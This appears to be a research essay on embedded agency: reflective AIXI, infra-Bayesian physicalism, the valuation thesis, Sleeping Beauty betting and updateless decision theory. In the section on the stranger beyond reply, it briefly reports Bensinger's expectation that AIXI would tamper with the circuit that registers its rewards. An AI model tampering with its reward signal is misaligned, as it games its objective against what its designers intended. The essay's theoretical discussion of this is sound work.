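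Kusum proves the same for computable rules that involve chance, the case that remains open for the ordinary prior. If a rule takes 100 bits to describe, including the theorem's constant, the expected number of forecasts that miss the rule's probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. This result covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. A reflective predictor that always goes left at the fork will learn that left leads to the field, but it gets no evidence about where the right path leads.

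Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Their main reservation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. They also assess Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and needs the optimal policy to be among its hypotheses, which reflective oracles can ensure. It also assumes that agent and environment are independent, which makes it less general than joint AIXI.

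The most extreme model they discuss is Orseau and Ring's, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. This seems to them to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. They leave updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism outside their paper's scope.

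### How infra-Bayesian physicalism represents actions

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the most developed formal theory of a physicalist agent. Kosoy and Appel's agent locates itself by its source code, so each of its hypotheses has to describe the results of programs as well as the physical state of the universe. These results include what 7 × 9 equals and what the agent's code would output after a given history. Each hypothesis also specifies how the physical state depends on these results. Different hypotheses can describe the physical state in different terms, for example as particles or as fields.

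In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, like Wyeth and Hutter's credal sets. The agent judges a plan by its highest expected loss across the set, where loss is a score the agent tries to minimize.

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis and works out which programs run in the world it describes. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world's physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis leaves the probability of each unspecified. If a lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1, something in the world must have computed the output, but if the lamp has the same chance of being lit either way, it is no evidence that the program is running.

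In an intermediate case, the lamp might be lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions share a probability of 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one, or 0.3 in total. The bridge transform therefore allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the world is not running the program.

The agent applies the same test to its own code. It treats a history as real if the world runs its code at every earlier stage of that history. To evaluate going right at the fork, it considers only the possibilities in which its code outputs "right" there, then finds the worst expected loss among them. The consequences of going right therefore depend on how the hypothesis connects the physical world to the output of the agent's code.

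### Why the transform needs more than ordinary probabilities

Kosoy says that if hypotheses are ordinary probability distributions, more or less every program counts as running under the transform. We can show that a program may not be running only if the hypothesis allows that program's result to be different while the physical world stays the same.

Suppose a hypothesis gives each output a probability of 1/2 and makes the lamp independent of the output. Changing every 0 to a 1 would give the output 1 a probability of 1, which contradicts the hypothesis. The program therefore counts as running even though nothing physical depends on it. If the hypothesis gives no probabilities for the output, the change is consistent with it, so the transform can leave open whether the program is running. Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2. Since everyone already knows the result, it makes little sense to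 ask whether the universe is running the calculation, and the answer is always yes.

The agent's own choices cause a similar problem. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the agent will go left, no possibilities remain once we require it to go right. The worst case over no possibilities has no loss, so the untried action looks perfect. Kosoy calls this result "Nirvana", and it corresponds to the division by zero at the fork. The agent avoids this problem by not assigning probabilities to its own future behaviour.

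Kosoy and Appel prove a separate equivalence for agents that act. They show how to convert a hypothesis about actions and observations into a physicalist one, and prove that every plan has the same expected loss under both. The equivalence requires the predicted observations to be consistent with the agent's plan and with the results of any other programs the agent runs on its computer. Those results also have to be independent of what the agent's own code would do.

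The second condition fails if the agent simulates itself. The physicalist agent then expects to experience the simulations, because its code is running in them. A typical phenomenalist agent expects only the inputs from its own sensors. The two may agree about every event in the computer but disagree about what the agent should expect to see, as physicalists with different locating maps do.

### The monotonicity principle

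The original bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the world might always reveal another computation, so every hypothesis allows that all programs are running. Because the agent judges plans by the worst case, it treats each world as if any harmful additional computations were running. Running one more program can therefore never make the agent's assessment worse, a constraint on the loss that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

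Kosoy illustrates this constraint with an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green room. Adding either experience to a world cannot make that world worse for the agent. The agent may prefer the red room to the green room, but it cannot consider experiencing the green room worse than experiencing neither.

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, destroying the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad on balance, however miserable its inhabitants. Their loss for a selfish agent counts only the best-off copy, so extra copies never do harm. If one copy has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 9, the total is 2. When a copy dies early, the formula assigns it the loss of the worst way its life could have continued, so nothing is worse for a selfish agent than death.

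People's preferences don't seem to work this way, since many can imagine lives worse than death. When a reader asked how the theory could model humans, Kosoy said she did not know. She and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the formalism, or that we should accept its strange consequences.

They also suggest that people who rank some lives below death may, in effect, doubt that death is final. An agent has never died before, so it cannot be certain what follows death. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it will not rank death as the worst outcome. The apparent difference in values would then be a difference in forecasts, though no living agent could test those forecasts.

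Kosoy later devised a version of the bridge transform that removes the monotonicity principle. It starts from the possibilities in which the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows, so a hypothesis can imply that a particular program is not running. An agent can then prefer that some computations never happen, or care about copies other than the best-off one.

The new version loses a convenient property of the old one, namely that narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities. Suppose a program has two possible results and the hypothesis says nothing about which is correct or how either relates to the physical world. The new transform then implies that the program is not running. If the agent rules out one of the results, the transform implies that the program is running, a possibility it had previously excluded. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in their original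 article and expected it to interfere with learning.

### Different forecasts or different choices?

The two robots at the fork disagree in their forecasts because they give different probabilities for what they would see on the right path. Anyone can find out what is there by sending a robot that way. If neither robot ever goes right, the disagreement lasts, but it is still about an observation that someone could make.

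Treating an action as evidence can also change a forecast. Suppose there are 1,000 robots of the kind described earlier, half at forks with a mine and half at forks with a pit. About 400 of the robots at forks with a mine go right, as do about 100 of those at forks with a pit. So about 400 of the 500 robots that go right find a mine, which matches joint AIXI's forecast of 0.8 rather than ordinary AIXI's forecast of 0.5.

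A reasoner might accept the forecast of 0.8 but refuse to use it to decide which way to go, because turning right does not create a mine. Causal decision theory supports this refusal because it evaluates an action only by what the action causes. It therefore recommends a different choice from evidential decision theory here, even given the same forecasts.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses, shows the same split. Two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent is 90 per cent sure that its copy will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so an evidential reasoner cooperates. A causal reasoner can accept the 90 per cent figure but still defects,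 because its choice does not affect the copy's and defecting has the higher payoff whatever the copy does.

How strongly the agent expects its copy to act as it does is a separate forecasting question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a simplicity prior over whole universes, including the agent itself, leads the agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because universes containing similar agents have shorter descriptions. A prior over one string of actions and percepts can represent the same expectation, so here too the form of the prior doesn't determine what the agent predicts.

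The monotonicity principle can lead agents with the same beliefs about the world to choose differently. Suppose two physicalists agree that pressing a button would create a miserable copy in another world and change nothing else. An agent that counts only its best-off copy has no objection to pressing it, but an agent whose loss includes the suffering of every copy will refuse.

An agent that uses infra-Bayesian physicalism can also ignore a hypothesis that it considers probable. Kosoy and Appel note that if a world contains so many copies that every possible history occurs, no plan makes much difference to the agent's loss there. Such a world therefore has little influence on the agent's decisions. A phenomenalist needs to give a hypothesis like All-a-Carte a low probability to make useful forecasts, whereas this physicalist can give it a high probability and still act as if the world were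 orderly.

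## Is the disagreement that remains about values?

Two reasoners whose induced priors agree for every series of actions will never disagree about an observation. If they are physicalists, they may still disagree about distant people, or about the contents of a cell that neither will ever read. According to what we can call the valuation thesis, such beliefs don't affect any forecast and matter only because a utility function can refer to things like those people or that cell. The thesis doesn't cover cases where the reasoners' forecasts differ, for example about what a camera will show after someone throws a towel over it.

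### The stranger beyond reply

Because space is expanding, a radio message sent today can reach some galaxies whose replies would never reach us. Imagine a stranger on a ship in one of those galaxies, and two worlds that give an agent exactly the same observations forever. In world L, the ship is sound and the stranger lives. In world D, the ship has a fault, and the stranger dies unless the agent sends a warning. The agent would lose an hour's sleep by sending it. It values that sleep at 1 and the stranger's life at 5.

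An agent that gives D a probability of 0.9 expects a gain of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 from sending the warning, so it does. An agent that gives D a probability of 0.1 expects a loss of 0.5 and goes to bed. A third agent, which values only its own sleep, goes to bed whatever it believes about the ship.

The third agent illustrates a general result. If an agent's utility depends only on what it does and observes, the expected utility of a plan is

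Σ P(x given the plan)·U(x),

where x runs over observation sequences. Worlds do not appear in this sum, so two such agents with the same utilities and the same induced priors will rank every plan alike. AIXI is an agent of this kind, because its rewards arrive as inputs. Bensinger calls it a "preference solipsist" and expects it to tamper with the circuit that registers its rewards once it learns how the circuit works. He adds that, unlike dropping the anvil, this would not be a mistake by AIXI's own standards. AIXI and its programmers could agree about everything that tampering would lead to and still want different things.

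This much of the thesis is hard to dispute. On a stronger version, the probabilities of L and D are also a kind of value, since nothing the agent could ever see bears on them. The first two agents would reject that description, because they value the stranger's life equally but disagree about whether the ship has a fault.

### Can a phenomenalist care about the stranger?

A phenomenalist's hypotheses are programs that print observations, and some of these programs work by simulating a world. A program that computes L simulates a living stranger in its working memory, and one that computes D simulates a dying one. A utility function could depend on the contents of that memory, and a phenomenalist with such a function might send the warning for the same reason as a physicalist.

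To do this, the phenomenalist has to track each program's weight, because the Solomonoff prior gives only the sum of the weights. Suppose the programs for L and D are the only two left, with a combined weight of 0.09. If L has 0.08 and D has 0.01, the probability of D is 1/9 and sending the warning has an expected value of about −0.44. If the weights are swapped, the expected value is about 3.44.

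Switching to another universal machine could reverse the weights in this way if D's program is three bits longer than L's on one machine and three bits shorter on the other. The choice of machine sets the 8-to-1 odds, and no evidence will change them, because the two programs print the same bits forever. A physicalist who weights worlds by description length has the same problem.

Other programs have workings that don't correspond to a single world. One might print the same observations from a compressed table and simulate nobody. Another might simulate L but, as a step in some calculation, run part of D in scratch memory and then erase it. It isn't clear whether a stranger dies under that hypothesis. The program's output doesn't determine the answer, so the phenomenalist needs a rule for which internal states count as people. This rule is another bridge, but it connects the program to the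 things the agent values instead of to its observations.

A physicalist also needs a way to recognise a person in a description of fields and particles, but has already decided which part of each hypothesis describes the world. A phenomenalist who keeps the program weights and makes the same decision is effectively a physicalist. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's posts claimed that AIXI would need something other than Solomonoff induction to have a utility function over states of the world. That seems right for an agent that keeps only the probabilities of strings, but too strong for one that keeps its programs.

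### Trading probability for utility

Someone who watched the agent send the warning could not infer that it thought the ship was faulty. A plan's expected utility is a sum of products, each a world's probability times the plan's utility in that world, and only the products affect the choice. Multiplying a world's probability by any positive factor and dividing all the utilities in that world by the same factor leaves every product unchanged. If the new probabilities don't sum to one, rescaling them so that they do multiplies every plan's expected utility by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

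| Agent | Probability of D | Probability of L | Utility of sending in D | Utility of sending in L | Expected utility of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.2 | −0.2 | 3.5 |

The second agent has peculiar values. It values the stranger's life at 9, and it values an hour's sleep at 1.8 in D but only 0.2 in L, although the hour feels the same in both. If we require the same hour to have the same value in every world, we exclude the second agent, and the first agent's choices then reveal its probabilities. But this requirement is an assumption about values that no choice can test.

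In practice, it is hard to find a prize with the same value in every world. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) points out that someone might think hyperinflation quite likely and still turn down ten dollars payable only if it happens, because ten dollars would then buy very little. He therefore imagines bets whose prize is the appearance of a happy planet far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. This prize works for bets on inflation or rain. But for a bet on "am I in a simulation?", its value may depend on whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. For a bet on the number of alien civilisations, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has a lot of life.

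Being able to trade probability against utility doesn't establish the bolder thesis, because we can do the same with ordinary forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella may give rain a probability of 0.9, or may give it 0.5 and mind getting wet more. A forecast of rain is still a belief, even though the choice alone doesn't separate it from the person's values. To separate them we need something else, which for rain can be waiting to see whether it falls.

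### Probability as a measure of caring

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four things that the probability of a possible world might measure.

| Interpretation | Dai's objection |
|---|---|
| How likely this world is to be the only real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and we know nothing about how that is determined |
| How likely I am to be in this world, if all possible worlds are real | Before any observation, there is no reason to favour one world, but the weights cannot all be equal |
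| How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| How much I care about this world, if all possible worlds are real | The weights are still arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be |

Dai leans towards the last interpretation because arbitrariness is the smallest problem there. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information. The Solomonoff prior, for example, contains information about the universal machine used to define it. The 8-to-1 odds on the stranger's ship have no justification as a belief beyond the choice of machine, but they may not need one if they express a preference.

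A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about simple worlds instead of worlds where all their wishes come true. Dai answered that moral philosophy has to choose the initial weights, just as it has to choose the utility function. He also asked what the commenter would do if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai argued, he must already care more about simple worlds. The commenter took the point seriously, but thought it left open what he would actually experience. He had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it hadn't worked.

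Matolcsi takes the caring interpretation further in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He thinks he gives only about 0.1 per cent of his concern to worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, and the rest to worlds weighted by qualities such as drama, beauty or goodness. He still behaves much like someone with a simplicity prior, because he thinks a person whose surroundings look simple has little influence on the other worlds.

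His calculation starts with the 0.1 per cent that he can influence directly. For any other kind of world, he allows a 0.1 per cent chance that the best way to influence it is through a life in simple-looking surroundings, then divides this by four because such a connection would be unnatural. The other worlds therefore contribute 0.999 × 0.00025, or about 0.025 per cent, which is a fifth of the total. He lowers their share to about 1 per cent because he thinks he is well placed to improve the simple worlds and knows little about helping the others. He admits that the numbers are more or less made up.

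This calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with concern in place of the prior and influence in place of the likelihood. Calling the weights "caring" therefore changes little about how they respond to evidence. Matolcsi also points to the excellent track record of simple physical laws, and notes that someone who always predicted the most dramatic outcome would often have been wrong. This argument is about forecasts, so it would support simple laws whatever one cared about.

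*PSA*, a forum post about how to weight all possible realities, objects both to letting our probabilities depend entirely on our preferences and to treating simplicity as an objective measure of how real a world is. It suggests using no measure and instead counting every occurrence of each possible next observation, in a number system where infinity plus one is greater than infinity, and then normalising the totals. It concedes that the result would depend on the order of the sum. Choosing that order brings back the arbitrariness that led Dai to the caring interpretation.

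### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails. They erase her memory of each waking, so she cannot tell which waking it is. At every waking, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on her probability for tails and on how many tickets she takes into account.

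| Probability of tails | Tickets counted on tails | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | One | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Both | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | One | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | Both | 4/5 |

If each ticket pays 1 on tails, a Beauty who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and considers only the ticket in front of her will pay up to 2/3 for it. One who gives tails a probability of 1/2 may reason that, if the coin lands tails, she will make the same choice at both wakings. Buying at price *p* then gains her 2(1 − *p*) on tails and loses her *p* on heads, so she also breaks even when *p* is 2/3. The two Beauties accept and refuse the same tickets, though they disagree about the probability of tails.

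Both Beauties simply want money, so no difference in values offsets their difference in beliefs. They also use different decision theories, causal for the first Beauty and evidential for the second. Choices therefore depend on how an agent evaluates actions as well as on its beliefs and values. *Bayesian Beauty* observes that degrees of belief are hard to interpret as betting odds if people who assign a probability of 1/2 should not bet at even odds here.

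The philosopher Briggs proves that both combinations that lead to a price of 2/3 are safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The other two combinations are not safe. For example, suppose Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and evaluates each bet separately. At even odds, she bets 15 on tails on Sunday, before the experiment, and 10 on heads at each waking. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 but loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall in either case.

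A Beauty who gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, and who counts both waking bets, accepts a different set of bets that guarantees a loss. On Sunday she bets 15 on heads at even odds, and at each waking she takes a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. On heads she wins 15 and loses 20, and on tails she loses 15 and wins 5 twice, so she too loses 5 either way. In both cases, a tiny bonus on each bet would make her prefer accepting it to refusing.

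Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant of the problem where the guarantee fails, because evidential decision theorists accept a losing set of bets whichever probability they believe in.

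*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects the evidential calculation. In its example, a bet wins 60 on heads and loses 40 at each waking on tails. If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 and counts both losses on tails, she expects to lose 10, so she refuses. According to the post, this figure measures only how welcome the news of her betting would be, and she should consider what her bet causes. If she counts one bet at a time, she expects to gain 10.

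Values do affect the answer when the prize is an experience. Matolcsi offers Beauty a choice at each waking. She can have a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number generator gives a number below *p*. Her probability for heads is the *p* at which she is indifferent between the two options. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the heads option is worth 1/2 of a chocolate on average and the generator option is worth 1.5*p*, so *p* is 1/3.

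Now suppose a second, identical chocolate adds nothing. Beauty then cares only about the chance of having at least one, which the generator gives her with a probability of

½·*p* + ½·[1 − (1 − *p*)²].

This equals 1/2 when *p* is about 0.382. Matolcsi thinks the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, so his figure lies between the two. He declines to choose between self-sampling and self-indication in general, and instead asks what the exact bet is.

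Armstrong's (2011) anthropic decision theory likewise focuses on the decision, and does not require a probability for being at one waking rather than another. Suppose tails creates two copies of the buyer instead of waking one person twice. A buyer who wants to maximize the copies' total winnings will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket. A buyer who wants to maximize the copies' average winnings compares a gain of 1 − *p* on tails with a loss of *p* on heads, and will pay at most 1/2. Both buyers think heads and tails are equally likely, so the difference in price comes from their values.

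The theory relies on what Armstrong calls "self-confirming linkings". If every copy believes that the others will choose as it does, they all reason their way to the same choice, and the belief comes true. He claims that agents who follow the theory can make certain gains, but not that it is the ideal decision theory.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Dai's updateless decision theory applies this approach to every decision. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible input, before considering any of its evidence. It gives each world a fixed weight, works out what would happen in each if its program followed a given policy, and picks the policy whose outcomes have the highest weighted total value. When an input arrives, the agent follows the policy without changing the weights.

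Beauty only has to compare buying a ticket at every waking with never buying one, so she doesn't need a probability for tails when she wakes. With a weight of 1/2 on each coin result, buying is worthwhile up to a price of 2/3. In most situations, the theory leads to the same actions as ordinary updating, because the action assigned to an input usually makes no difference in worlds where that input never occurs. Only the worlds that produce the input then affect the choice.

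Dai thought that this approach also removed the need for bridge hypotheses, and suggested in the discussion of Bensinger's posts that someone might already have solved the problem Bensinger was writing up. He argued that logical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. What a decision program outputs for a given input is also a logical fact. An agent can therefore ask what would follow, in every world that contains its program, if the program produced a certain output. According to Dai, it can do this without hypotheses about how experiences correspond to physical states.

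Another participant applied this reasoning to the anvil. An updateless agent would search its models of the world for things that depend on its output and find that dropping the anvil destroys most of them, leaving it with little influence over what happens next. Unless its preferences were very strange, it would rank this outcome low without having to predict the end of its own observations.

Yudkowsky agreed that updateless decision theory might be part of the answer, but listed several problems that it leaves unsolved:

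- which prior over universes to use
- how to find the processes in a universe that carry out the agent's own computation
- how to reason with a model smaller than the world, without simulating every atom
- how an agent made of parts can modify itself

He also pointed out that in the theory, as he would write it, an agent chooses among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so someone has to specify what counts as an input. If an engineer adds a new sensor, the agent needs a way to extend the map. An agent with bridge hypotheses could learn to treat any event in its memory as an observation.

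Dai replied that a preprocessor could convert all sensory data into a fixed format. He accepted that the choice of prior was an open problem, but he thought that finding one's own computation in the world was an instance of a general problem about logical uncertainty, which any capable AI would have to solve anyway. Dai counted reducing one problem to another in this way as solving it, but Yudkowsky did not.

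Dai seems right that the agent needs no separate theory of experience. However, finding the agent's program in a world is very close to what a locating map does, and different rules for what counts as running the program can make different policies best. Updateless decision theory therefore still needs some of what the bridge provides, but moves it into the agent's account of its own influence. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is one attempt to supply a rule for what counts as running the program.

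The theory shows that an agent could get by with weights that it regards only as measures of how much it cares about different worlds. One participant noted that such an agent might not care about worlds that depart from the standard probabilities of quantum mechanics. But the theory was not designed to predict what the agent will see next.

### Forecasts without bets

*Bayesian Mindset* describes the ideal of separating disagreements about how the world is from disagreements about what we care about, so that debates about probabilities can be impersonal and accountable. For example, we can score a forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.7 by checking the weather the next day, but we can't score a preference for chocolate against any observation.

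Scoring is less neutral when a forecaster has several copies or wakings. Briggs uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The table gives Beauty's expected score for her forecast of heads.

| Probability of heads | Expected total over all wakings | Expected average per waking |
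|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Minimising the total score favours 1/3, and minimising the average favours 1/2. Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times and show Beauty the coin at the end of each waking. Their log will contain about 1,500 wakings, of which about 500 followed heads. If Beauty keeps only her memory of the last waking in each experiment, she will remember heads about 500 times in 1,000. Both records are accurate. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should minimise the total and evidential decision theorists the average, so the score alone cannot settle the dispute. An ordinary forecaster has only one record and so doesn't face this problem.

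Briggs also has an argument for 1/3 that involves neither bets nor scores. Suppose a friend rolls a die and puts red paper in Beauty's room on Monday and blue on Tuesday if the result is odd, or blue on Monday and red on Tuesday if it is even. The colour is irrelevant to the coin. But if she sees red, she can rule out the combination of heads and an even number, since on heads she wakes only on Monday. If she started with 1/2 for heads, three equally probable combinations remain, and only one includes heads. Her probability falls to 1/3, and the same happens if she sees blue. If she started with 1/3, her probability does not change. Briggs objects to the 1/2 answer because irrelevant information can shift it. A defender of 1/2 may dispute this, but the dispute would be about evidence and would not depend on what Beauty wants.

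People also have expectations when they have nothing to gain or lose. In the earlier case of the green and red walls, agents who use self-sampling and agents who use self-indication expect red with different probabilities, even if they prefer neither colour and have no decision to make. Matolcsi would say that they are still betting, because to anticipate an event is to wager time on thinking about its consequences, and to be surprised is to lose that wager. A commenter objects that the probability of an event and the way to win a hypothetical bet on it are different concepts, even if they lead to the same numbers. The commenter seems right, because whether the time was well spent depends on which colour the agent sees, and the agent's preferences do not determine that.

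This leaves the stranger's ship, where the agent will never see anything that favours 0.9 over 0.1. But the stranger will find out whether the ship has a fault, and an onlooker there could score both forecasts. If only one of the two worlds is real, the agents disagree about a fact, and neither can settle it. Dai's interpretation assumes that both worlds are real, so one stranger is on a sound ship, another is on a faulty one, and the same agent exists in both worlds with the same observations. On that assumption, neither agent is wrong about whether a faulty ship exists, and the bolder thesis becomes much more plausible, because 0.9 can measure how much the stranger on the faulty ship counts.
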